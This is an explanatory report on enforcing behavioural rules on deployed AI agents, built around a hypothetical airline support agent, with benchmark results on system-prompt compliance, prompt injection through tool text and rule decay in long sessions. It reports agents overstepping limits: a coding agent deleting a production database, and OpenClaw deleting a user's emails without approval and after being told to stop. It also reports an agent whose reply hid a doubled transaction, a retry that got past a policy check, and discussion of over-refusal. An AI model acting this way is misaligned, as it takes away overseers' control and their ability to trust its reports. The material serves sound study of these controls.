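# Enforcing behavioural requirements on deployed AI systems: system prompts, workflow controls and audit records

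## What has to be enforced, on which parts of the system, and by whom

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use such models to build customer-service desks, coding assistants and claims handlers. They have rules, called behavioural requirements, that limit what these products may do, set the order in which they must take certain steps, and specify what they must tell people. Giving the model written rules is not enough to enforce them, because the model is only one part of the deployed system and the company itself may have reasons to let a rule lapse.

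An airline serves as the example throughout. It runs a support agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, and this agent answers customers, looks up bookings, changes them and pays refunds. The airline plans to run the service for two years, and five rules must hold for all of that time:

- R1: No refund above 500 dollars goes to a customer without a supervisor's approval.
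- R2: No customer record leaves the company.
- R3: The agent states fare conditions correctly and completely.
- R4: The agent checks a customer's identity before any change to the account.
- R5: Every complaint gets an answer within two days.

### The parts of the system

The model cannot itself pay a refund or open a customer file. It emits a call, a piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, and the surrounding system executes the call because it holds the code, network addresses and credentials (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). The simulated airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has a typical set of tools for looking up a customer, searching flights, booking or cancelling a reservation, sending a travel certificate and transferring the customer to a human.

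According to *Phronix* (2026), the model also samples its answer afresh on every call and keeps nothing beyond what the caller puts back into the prompt. A rule sent in one call therefore has no effect on later calls unless the harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends it again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this arrangement as agent = model + harness. The harness assembles the context (all the text available to the model when it produces its next output), carries out the tool calls and tracks how far the task has got. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it also determines how the system catches, constrains or repairs errors.

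The system prompt is the set of standing instructions placed at or near the start of the context, before the user's messages. According to Weber, the prompt gives an agent its identity, while the model behind it is "in principle interchangeable". The airline's system prompt would contain R1 to R5 in plain English, along with the tone of voice and the opening hours.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for running agents in which the log is an append-only list of everything that happened, stored outside both the harness and the context. Contexts have a size limit, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. This can remove a customer's remark from the context, but because the log is separate, the remark remains there.

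### One refund request

A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks for her 640 dollars back. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide to tool use, breaks such an exchange into five steps. For the airline they run as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the definitions of the available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for the details of her reservation.
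3. The airline's own code runs the lookup in the booking database.
4. The harness sends a second request, which contains everything from the first plus the call and its result.
5. The model returns either a reply to the customer or another tool call, here a refund of 640 dollars, and the cycle starts again.

Step five produces a line of text that names a refund function and an amount. No money moves until the airline's code runs that function, and the code can also refuse it or hold it for a supervisor. R1 depends on which of these the code does. When the code already has the order number, OpenAI advises operators to define a refund function with no parameters and have the code supply the number, so that the model cannot enter the wrong one.

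In step four, the second request carries the customer's booking record to the company that serves the model, unless the airline runs the model on its own machines. If R2 is read literally, the agent then breaks it at its first lookup. Before anyone can write a check for R2, the airline has to rewrite the rule so that "leaves the company" means going to anyone other than the airline and suppliers with a contractual duty to protect the data.

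### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the model and usually serves it. The airline is the operator, which builds a product on the model and deploys it. Under EU law, an operator is called the deployer in some roles and the provider in others. The airline's customers are the users. An auditor examines the records to judge whether the airline followed its rules, and a regulator can demand those records or penalise the airline.

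In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic names itself, operators and end users as the three "principals" the model is to help. Auditors and regulators are not on the list, which is reasonable because they put no text into the context. They have to work through the organisations and whatever records those organisations keep.

Control over the prompt text is already split between developer and operator, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows for OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt opens with a system message, tool definitions and instructions. OpenAI's server sets their order and the content of the system message, while the client software supplies the tool definitions and instructions. Each piece of text also has a role that determines its priority in a conflict. The next section covers this instruction hierarchy.

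The machinery can also be split between operator and developer in more than one way. An airline that writes its own harness holds the code and the logs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a hosted arrangement in which the operator defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, while Anthropic runs the loop and by default stores the event history on its own servers. The developer then holds some of the records that would show whether the airline complied with R1.

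### Instructing, preventing, detecting, proving, obliging

People use "enforcing a rule" for at least five different activities. For two of the airline's rules they look like this:

| | R1, the refund limit | R3, the fare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | A sentence in the system prompt | A sentence in the system prompt, with the fare rules attached |
| Preventing | Payment code rejects amounts above 500 dollars that lack an approval | The harness inserts approved wording in place of the model's own |
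| Detecting | A nightly search for large refunds without approval | Staff compare a sample of chats with the fare rules |
| Proving | A record that ties each payment to its approval | The transcript, kept with the fare rules in force that day |
| Obliging | A contract or law that makes the airline keep the limit | Consumer law that makes the airline pay for wrong answers |

Instructing an agent to follow a rule may not prevent it from breaking the rule, as a benchmark for support agents shows. In τ-bench, as described in *J-tau* (2026), an agent resolves simulated customers' requests while following a company policy. (*J-tau* also reports that some tasks are unsolvable and that the scoring overstates some models' performance.) *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which extends τ-bench, prints the airline policy in full. A customer may cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours,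 if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if her insurance covers the reason. According to the policy, the booking interface "does not check that cancellation rules are met", so the agent has to check them itself. A cancellation that breaks the policy still goes through. This suits a benchmark, which can measure whether agents follow a rule only if they are able to break it. An airline that copied the design would be relying solely on the agent to follow the written policy. It would also fall short of R4, because the policy has the agent obtain a user ID before it changes a booking, and someone other than the customer may know that ID.

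Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on such sentences "Pretty Please" enforcement, and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo accepts that such a sentence can steer a model towards suitable plans, but considers it a mistake to count it as enforcement when a firmer mechanism is available.

Whether a deterministic mechanism is available depends on how precisely the rule can be stated. Baracaldo sorts rule definitions from strict to fuzzy and mechanisms from hard (deterministic) to soft (dependent on a model's judgement), and recommends hard mechanisms wherever the definition supports them. R4, which forbids any account change before an identity check is completed, is fairly strict. R1 becomes strict once the airline decides whether two 300-dollar refunds on one booking count as a single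 600-dollar refund. R3 is mixed because a program can compare a quoted fee with the fare table, but deciding whether an answer was complete for the customer's situation takes judgement.

Blocking actions cannot enforce R5, because the airline breaks it by doing nothing. Security engineers call such a rule an obligation, meaning that somebody must complete an action within a set time. A model that runs only when the harness calls it will not detect that two days have passed, so R5 needs a clock and a queue outside the model, and probably a person who receives the overdue cases.

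Detecting means finding the breaches that prevention missed. Proving goes further and requires a record from which an outsider can determine whether the rule was kept. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case close to R2. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Suppose the log shows the lookup and the email, but omits that a policy check stopped an earlier version and that a human approved the second attempt. The auditor then cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check. The paper therefore allows three verdicts on a rule: complied, violated, or undecidable from the record. If the airline's log keeps refund amounts but has no field for approvals, R1 is undecidable for every refund above 500 dollars, whatever else the log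 contains.

None of this obliges the airline to do anything. An engineer can delete the payment check in an afternoon, and a manager can decide that nobody has time to read the nightly report. Software can constrain the agent, but the organisation decides whether to keep the software in place, and only a law, a contract or some other outside pressure can make it do so. Machines, in turn, cannot currently enforce regulations such as the EU's data protection law directly, Baracaldo notes; someone first has to break them down into smaller rules.

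### Two senses of continuity

The five rules must hold for two years, during which most of the system will change. A continuity requirement is a requirement that something persist through such change, and the term covers two different things.

The behaviour persists in the sense that the agent still asks for approval at 640 dollars after a four-hour conversation, an edit to the system prompt, or the release of a new model. Because the model is stateless, this persistence is a property of the whole system, not of the model alone. In a mild example from Anthropic of how the parts interact, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, and the resets were no longer needed. The change of model did no harm here, but a harness that compensated for one model's tendency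 to skip identity checks could as easily miss a different tendency in its successor.

Changing models can also require changing code. OpenAI requires its newer Responses interface for tool calling with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so an airline that had built on the older Chat Completions interface would have to rework its integration before these models could call its tools. The code it reworks may well include the R1 check. Anthropic describes the routine for its hosted agents as switching to the new model, rerunning the evaluations and shipping. This routine protects R1 to R5 only to the extent that the airline's evaluations test for them.

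In the other sense, users keep access to the service, get notice before it ends, or keep their data. A customer with an open complaint on the day the airline switches the agent off still has a claim to an answer under R5, and she may need the transcript of what the agent told her. One sense can hold without the other, since a service can remain available for years while its behaviour drifts, and an agent can follow every rule until the airline shuts it down without notice.

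### When a requirement binds an organisation

A company can announce a rule, put it in the system prompt and even write code for it without being bound by it. Five questions help to tell the difference. They are a home-made test and come from no statute or standard:

1. Can anyone check compliance?
2. Who may complain?
3. Who sees the evidence?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Who may change the rule?

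British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a dispute about something very like R3 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The web page linked in the answer ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada declined to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

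Judged by the five questions, the duty in this case bound the airline, though lightly. Anyone could check the chatbot's answer against the web page, and Moffatt could complain himself, cheaply and without a lawyer. The evidence was weaker, because it came from a screenshot he had happened to take, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have used a language model. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, about fifteen months after the purchase. It could rewrite its bereavement policy whenever it liked, but it could not change its duty to take reasonable care that its statements were not misleading.

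R1 does much worse. The airline can easily check it, but a customer who received 640 dollars without a supervisor's approval has no reason to complain. The loss falls on the airline, whose managers may raise the limit at any time. As it stands, R1 binds the agent and perhaps the staff. Under R2, a customer whose record left the company has good reason to complain but will probably never hear about it, so enforcement depends heavily on whether anybody outside the airline can see the evidence.

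## How a system prompt works and how often it is obeyed

The easiest way for the airline to apply R1 to R5 is to write them into the system prompt. Developers train their models to give this text priority over customers' messages, and most models follow it most of the time, even when a customer asks for the opposite. How often they follow it varies widely with the model, the type of rule and the wording.

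### From text to priority

The messages that the harness sends with each call have roles such as system, user or tool. Providers' interfaces differ slightly. In one experiment, *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) sent the same system instruction to OpenAI's model as a chat message and to Anthropic's model in a dedicated system field. The serving software joins the messages into one sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. The model computes its next piece of output from the whole sequence.

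The role marker is part of the model's input, and it has an effect only because the developer trained the model to treat the text it marks differently. No program compares R1 with the customer's message and deletes whichever ranks lower.

Wallace and colleagues described such training in 2024 in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the paper that gave the idea its name. According to Zeng's summary in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), they generated synthetic prompts with conflicting instructions and used them to further train GPT-3.5 Turbo to favour the privileged instruction. The model then followed the intended order more often and better resisted prompt injection, in which instructions are placed in text that the model will read as part of its work. In a newer training set, IH-Challenge (2026), each example contains a protected instruction, a slot for a later, lower-ranked message meant to defeat it,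 and a grader that determines whether the attempt succeeded, according to Kariyappa and Suh (2026) in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. Such training makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it.

Kariyappa and Suh also define the target behaviour exactly. A context C is a list of messages in order of time, each with a privilege level ℓ, and the levels run system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool. I(C) is the set of all instructions in the context. The instructions that the model should follow are then

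A(C) = I(C) \ { i : some j in I(C) has ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i) and conflicts with i }

An instruction applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. "Refund me right now, no supervisor" does not apply because it conflicts with R1. "Please answer in Spanish" applies if the system prompt doesn't prescribe a language.

The hard part is determining what belongs in I(C), because whether a text contains an instruction can depend on what the user asked for. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. The email is information to report if the user wanted a summary of the inbox. But if the user wanted the agent to answer the emails, it becomes a request for project details and may conflict with a system rule against sharing them. A filter that looked only at the email could not distinguish these cases.

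### The published orders of priority

OpenAI sets out its order of authority in a public document called the Model Spec. It uses "developer" for the company that builds on its models, which this report calls the operator. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels in the December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user. The October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), separates root-level rules from defaults at the user and guideline levels, which users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the rules nobody outside the company can override are mostly prohibitions. For example, the model will generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse has low authority, but it should refuse to help a user with a bomb.

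R1 to R5 would be developer-level instructions, which rank above the customer's wishes and below OpenAI's own hard rules. Anthropic's constitution likewise does not count tools or documents among its three principals, the parties whose instructions the model is meant to follow.

Two sentences in the same system prompt have the same rank, so rank can't settle a contradiction between them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the Model Spec, reports that within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that, later instructions override earlier ones. Under that rule, if somebody at the airline adds "resolve refund requests in one conversation" at the bottom of the prompt, it may weaken R1 at the top. This is one reason to treat prompt edits as changes to the system.

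### Compliance when instructions conflict

These documents describe what developers aim for. *IH-BENCHMARK*, published by McCauley, Kan and Martin in July 2026, reports the broadest recent measurement of what models do. All three work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, and their paper has not yet passed peer review.

The study uses 2,688 test scenarios built from templates. In 2,323 of these, two instructions of different rank conflict; the other 365 are controls without a conflict. In some conflicts, the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt. In the rest, text returned by a tool, such as a web page or a support ticket, contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The team ran 32 model configurations through every scenario five times and scored each run as a pass or a fail. Programs scored the runs where possible, for instance by checking for a forbidden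 word or tool call. Another model judged the criteria that needed interpretation, and its verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses the team checked.

On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with tool text. The models' overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The averages in the controls were 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the failures came from the conflicts rather than an inability to do the tasks. Closed models scored higher than models with downloadable weights, by about 10 percentage points in conflicts with users and 24 in conflicts with tool text.

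The averages differ by type of rule. The airline's rules fit the benchmark's categories only loosely, but the match gives some idea of where a prompt is weak:

| Type of rule | Compliance when the user contradicts the system prompt | Compliance when tool text contradicts the user | Closest airline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and stance | 93.8% | not tested | none |
| Permitted amounts, targets and other tool parameters | 91.5% | 76.7% | R1 |
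| Language, wording and layout | 84.5% | 49.8% | none |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% | R3 |
| Limits on disclosure | 82.0% | 80.3% | R2 |
| Permission to use a tool at all | 71.0% | 77.7% | none |
| Keeping to the task and its required steps | not tested | 66.6% | R4 |

Models obeyed narrow prohibitions more often than broad ones. They respected a ban on one named tool in 89.5% of conflicts, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. The weak point for R3 is completeness. When users pressed the model to leave out details that the system prompt required, it included them in only 68.7% of cases. Leaving out a correct condition can cost a customer just as much as giving a wrong one, as the Air Canada chatbot did.

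Tool text is a particular problem for R1 because a supervisor's approval will reach the agent through a tool. McCauley and colleagues note that a system prompt can delegate authority to a tool, such as an authenticated permission checker, but that a document does not gain authority by stating that it contains a decision. The airline's agent therefore has to accept an approval from the approval system and disregard the sentence "a supervisor has approved this" in a customer's attachment. Average compliance ranged from 64.0% to 75.4% depending on how the tool text presented its instruction.

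### Stricter wording

Operators usually respond to a broken rule by wording it more firmly. McCauley and colleagues tested this on 99 scenarios in which the user directly asked the model to break a system rule. With a plain statement of the rule, average compliance was 78.3%. When they added clauses that strengthened the rule, including an order to ignore attempts to override it, compliance rose to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, compliance fell to 85.0%.

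To pass at the strictest level, a model had to keep the rule and also produce the scripted refusal. A model that did not reveal the forbidden word but declined in its own words passed at the middle level and failed at the strictest. The last number therefore does not show whether models broke the original rule more or less often.

The effect also depended on the model. With the scripted refusal, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. Warnings about untrusted tool text had equally uneven effects. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok 4.20 from about 31% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite, which also started at about 31%, reached only 35.2%. The airline can't assume that wording that worked for someone else's model will work for its own.

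The benchmark tests only conflicts by design, whereas most people who write to an airline don't ask the agent to break a rule, so its rates are not rates per customer. On the other hand, each scenario has only one user message, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations, as the next section describes. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may well score higher.

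### Written policy in business tasks

Even without a conflict, adding a policy to a prompt can have the wrong effect. Barbieri and colleagues took 200 real incidents from a financial institution's security operations centre, where staff respond to attacks on its computers. They asked two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to propose a response plan for each incident from a list of five actions. Half of the runs included the written policy, with one line per rule. A program then checked the plans. Two rules came into play in these incidents, one requiring approval to restore a machine to service and the other requiring approval to isolate it from the network.

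The policy text reduced the share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, an effect the team calls borderline, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across three repetitions of the whole experiment, the rate for the worst combination stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%.

The paper doesn't establish why this happened. One possibility is that a line explaining when an action needs approval also leads the model to consider taking that action. The scoring may have added to the effect. The models only drafted plans for a human analyst, who could still have sought approval, but the program counted an action as a violation whenever the incident file held no evidence of approval. The policy text was also in the user message, so the experiment didn't test whether models give system prompts priority. It does show that operators can't assume a model will follow a rule because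 it is in the prompt, and that they need to test a prompt change by comparing results with and without it on the model they use.

Businesses give agents requirements as well as prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems at Salesforce on 555 simulated customer-service and sales tasks. Each task's checks specified which tools the agent had to call, with which values and in what order, what it had to tell the customer, and what the database had to contain at the end. A system passed a task only if every check succeeded.

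In 165 of the tasks, the list included something the agent must not do, such as calling a certain tool or changing a protected record. The sixteen systems obeyed all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions the completion rate was 82.1%, although the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. In 644 trials, nearly three quarters of the failures, the agent did nothing forbidden but failed to do something required.

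The 91.2% may overstate how reliably the agents follow rules. An agent can avoid a forbidden action because it followed the rule, because it got stuck before the rule mattered, or because the surrounding software never gave it the tool. An agent could also comply fully with R1 by refusing every refund, but it would then be useless to the airline.

The airline would also learn little from the agent's own account of its work. Banerjee and colleagues examined four systems in detail and found that grading only the reply to the customer overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one trial, the reply, the tool calls and their order all passed, but the agent had processed a $15.50 checkout twice, and only the doubled loyalty balance in the database revealed the error.

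### Better judgement or more refusals

When a firmer prompt leads to fewer violations, the model may have become better at recognising the cases the rule covers, or it may simply be refusing more often, including when it should have helped. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these explanations with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception and memory.

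The method needs two rates. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The quantity d′ measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests, and c measures reluctance to refuse. A lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

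Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They wrote each prompt at three levels of clarity: a vague statement, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a fallback for doubtful cases. As clarity increased, average c, which measures response bias, fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363. Average d′, which measures how well a model discriminates, hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), and its differences were not statistically significant. The priority named in the prompt had some effect on d′ and a much larger effect on c. Differences in d′ depended overwhelmingly on the model.

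The formulas imply that a model with exactly the averages for vague prompts would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones, while a model with the averages for the clearest prompts would refuse about 80% and 5.8%. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, then out of 10,000 requests the clearest prompts would stop about 5 more unsafe ones than the vague prompts, and refuse roughly 120 more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe request can do.

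This study covers harmful requests, such as those in public safety tests, not business rules like R1. The three most advanced models, GPT-6 Astra among them, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did most of the labelling, and a human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with only 68.6% of the final labels. Still, all 13 models were more likely to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. An airline that tightens its wording on refunds should therefore count the valid refunds that its agent now declines, as well as the invalid ones it no longer grants.

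### Where compliance fails inside the model

A model can break a rule because it overlooked the rule, because it gave the wrong instruction priority, or because its reasoning reached the right decision but its answer did not follow that decision. These failures need different remedies, but they look the same in the final answer.

Zeng measured how strongly the words of two conflicting instructions pushed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, towards the first word of its output. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the opposite one was in the user's message, the system prompt had at least as much influence in only 6.5% of cases. Zeng then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a large majority of professionals. That instruction had at least as much influence as the other in 71% of cases. The model did detect the conflict with the system prompt, since the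 two instructions pushed in opposite directions in about a quarter of cases, but it seldom favoured the system prompt. Current commercial models have had far more training on such conflicts, so these percentages don't apply to them.

Kariyappa and Suh studied newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected answers that broke the higher-ranking instruction in conflicts with a known correct resolution. They then had an evaluating model find the first error in the reasoning for each answer. The written reasoning is useful evidence, though it may not record everything that determined the answer.

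The main cause differed between models. Qwen3.6-35B mostly applied the wrong order of priority when the conflicting instructions were close together. On safety conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right decision in its reasoning but failed to carry it out. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret access code and prohibited including it in any response. The user asked for the system's instructions as program code. The model reasoned that the access code had to stay out of its answer, but then included it. For R2, a mention of the privacy rule in the model's reasoning is therefore not evidence that the message to the customer complied with the rule.

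A separate check by the same model helps in many of these cases. Kariyappa and Suh had each model draft an answer, review the draft against the higher-ranking instructions and rewrite it if necessary. This removed 81% to 99% of violations of rules about form and wording in the three models they tried, but made the typical response 48% slower. The review was less reliable at protecting secrets, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved refusals that quoted the protected phrase. It cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by only 30% when an adversary adapted his messages over several attempts.

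### From one case to three hundred

Suppose the airline chooses a good model, words R1 well and reaches 99% compliance in the cases where the rule matters. If 300 such cases come in and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number of violations is three.

At 99.9% compliance per case, the chance of at least one violation is still 26%. To bring it below 5%, the airline would need a rate of about 99.983%, or one failure in roughly 5,850 cases. To be 95% confident of such a rate, it would need to test about 17,500 independent cases without a single failure. GPT 5.4 scored 100% in IH-Benchmark on rules about tool parameters when users contradicted them, but those tests are only a fraction of 499 scenarios, each run five times, which is too few to establish such a rate.

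Real cases are probably not independent. Banerjee and colleagues ran their tasks three times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 85.53% of attempts on average. If every task had the same chance of success in every run, it would have succeeded all three times on about 63% of tasks. It did so on 78.2%, so its failures tended to recur on the same tasks. A storm that brings the airline 200 nearly identical refund requests might lead to 200 correct answers or a great many wrong ones. A faulty prompt edit would affect every case at once.

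Dependence of this kind changes the chance of a violation but does not make the rule safer. In the extreme case, where all 300 cases go wrong together or none does, there is a 1% chance that the airline pays out 300 unapproved refunds. The expected number is still three. People also repeat requests that failed. Someone who wants to get around a rule will look for the kind of case that the agent handles worst, so the average failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often such a person can succeed.

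Whether three violations in 300 are acceptable depends on the rule. For R1, they might cost the airline a couple of thousand dollars, which it could reasonably accept in return for a simpler system. For R2, three customers' records would have left the company, and it could not undo the disclosure.

### What only the prompt can do

The payment code can block a payment of 640 dollars, but it can't explain to a grieving customer which fare she qualifies for. Software outside the model has no practical way to decide which of twenty fare conditions matter to her and put them in words she will understand. Much of what the airline wants from its agent is similarly hard to handle in outside code. The agent should be polite without being effusive, ask a question when a request is ambiguous, and notice that someone who mentions a funeral may need the bereavement conditions even if she hasn't asked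 for them.

Prompts are fairly good at steering this sort of behaviour. In the IH-Benchmark tests, models stuck to permitted topics in 97.1% of conflicts with the user and obeyed a ban on disparaging remarks in 96.4%. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of responses with a clarifying question from 32.3% to 47.4%, a substantial shift, although more than half still didn't ask one. R3 therefore depends on the prompt more than the airline's other rules do, and the fare conditions have to be in the context and up to date.

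R1 belongs in the prompt even when the payment code enforces it. An agent that doesn't know about the limit will promise the customer her 640 dollars, and the code will then stop the payment. The airline would have complied with R1 but made a false statement to a customer, and *Moffatt* suggests that it might be liable for that statement.

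## Why instructions lose force in long sessions

IH-Benchmark measured exchanges with a single user message, but a customer stuck at an airport may write to the airline's agent thirty times in an afternoon. The agent looks up bookings and fares between messages, and by evening it may break a rule it followed at noon. The rule may still be in the context, but the model follows it less reliably because so much other text surrounds it. Or the harness may have removed the rule when it shortened the conversation to save space. An engineer can tell which happened by reading the text the harness sent with the last call to the model.

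### When the rule is still in the context

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested twelve models in a scripted session about a fault in a web application. On the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's response), the model read a policy file with eight rules about format. Three rules required an opening word, a closing tag and an incident number, and the other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and a program checked that answer against all eight rules. The study had 4,416 trials, about 30 for each combination of model, session length and set-up.

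Results for each rule exist for only four of the models. The ban on bullet points showed the clearest decline:

| Turn | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in all of these answers, at every length, so an operator who monitored only for the number would have seen nothing wrong. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and warns that rules such as "never forward customer data" are prohibitions.

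The data support a narrower conclusion, because apart from the ban on bullet points, only Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell a long way, from 100% to 53%. Compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher in all four models. Models did not always follow requirements either, as Qwen left out the required closing tag in more than half of its answers at every length.

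For the other eight models, the study recorded only whether an answer broke at least one rule. The share of answers that did so rose between turns 5 and 25, from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend, and GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial from the start. Most of these models are now old, and Gemma's results show that a decline in compliance is not inevitable.

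Gamage suggests that as other text accumulates, the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention (how heavily it weights earlier text when computing the next word), but could not measure this directly. Another possibility is that models imitate their own earlier answers. Each answer that begins with the required word is an example for the next, whereas an answer without bullet points gives no visible example of that rule. A single answer with bullet points may then encourage more of them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

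The proposed remedy is to repeat the rules before the session reaches a "safe turn depth", which is 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. "Safe" is an overstatement, because at that depth the model already breaks the rule in half of its answers. The paper also reports no test of the remedy. The rules it covers concerned only formatting and came from a file rather than the system prompt, which ranks higher in the instruction hierarchy. Compliance with a rule like R2 in a system prompt could decline more slowly or more quickly.

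A study of coding agents gives more reason to doubt that requirements persist. Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions in a project, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a simple instruction in this file that required the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed with a particular comment. The study ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a program to check 16,050 functions. Without the instruction, the agent never added the comment.

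The study varied four features of the files that practitioners often worry about:

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Five positions, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

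None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect. For position and number of files, the study can rule out only differences larger than about six percentage points.

Within sessions, the odds of compliance (the ratio of compliant to non-compliant functions) fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At a constant rate, an agent that began at 75% compliance would be at about 56% fifteen functions later. The actual decline was uneven. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page, but showed no overall decline when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

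The task affected compliance more than any feature of the files did. Compliance was 71.3% for the analytics page and 45.1% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar. If customer service is similar, the airline will learn little about R1 from short test chats and may gain little from moving the rule to the top of the prompt. The airline should test R1 late in long sessions, on the kinds of requests customers make.

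### When a summary leaves the rule out

Compaction can remove a rule altogether. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, summarises older messages and keeps recent ones intact, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. A rule that the user typed at the beginning is among the first things summarised, and the summary may omit it.

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting emails without her approval. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The same routine had worked for weeks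 on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

The compaction explanation rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She was not entirely sure of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were recent. She had worded her orders in several ways, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop".

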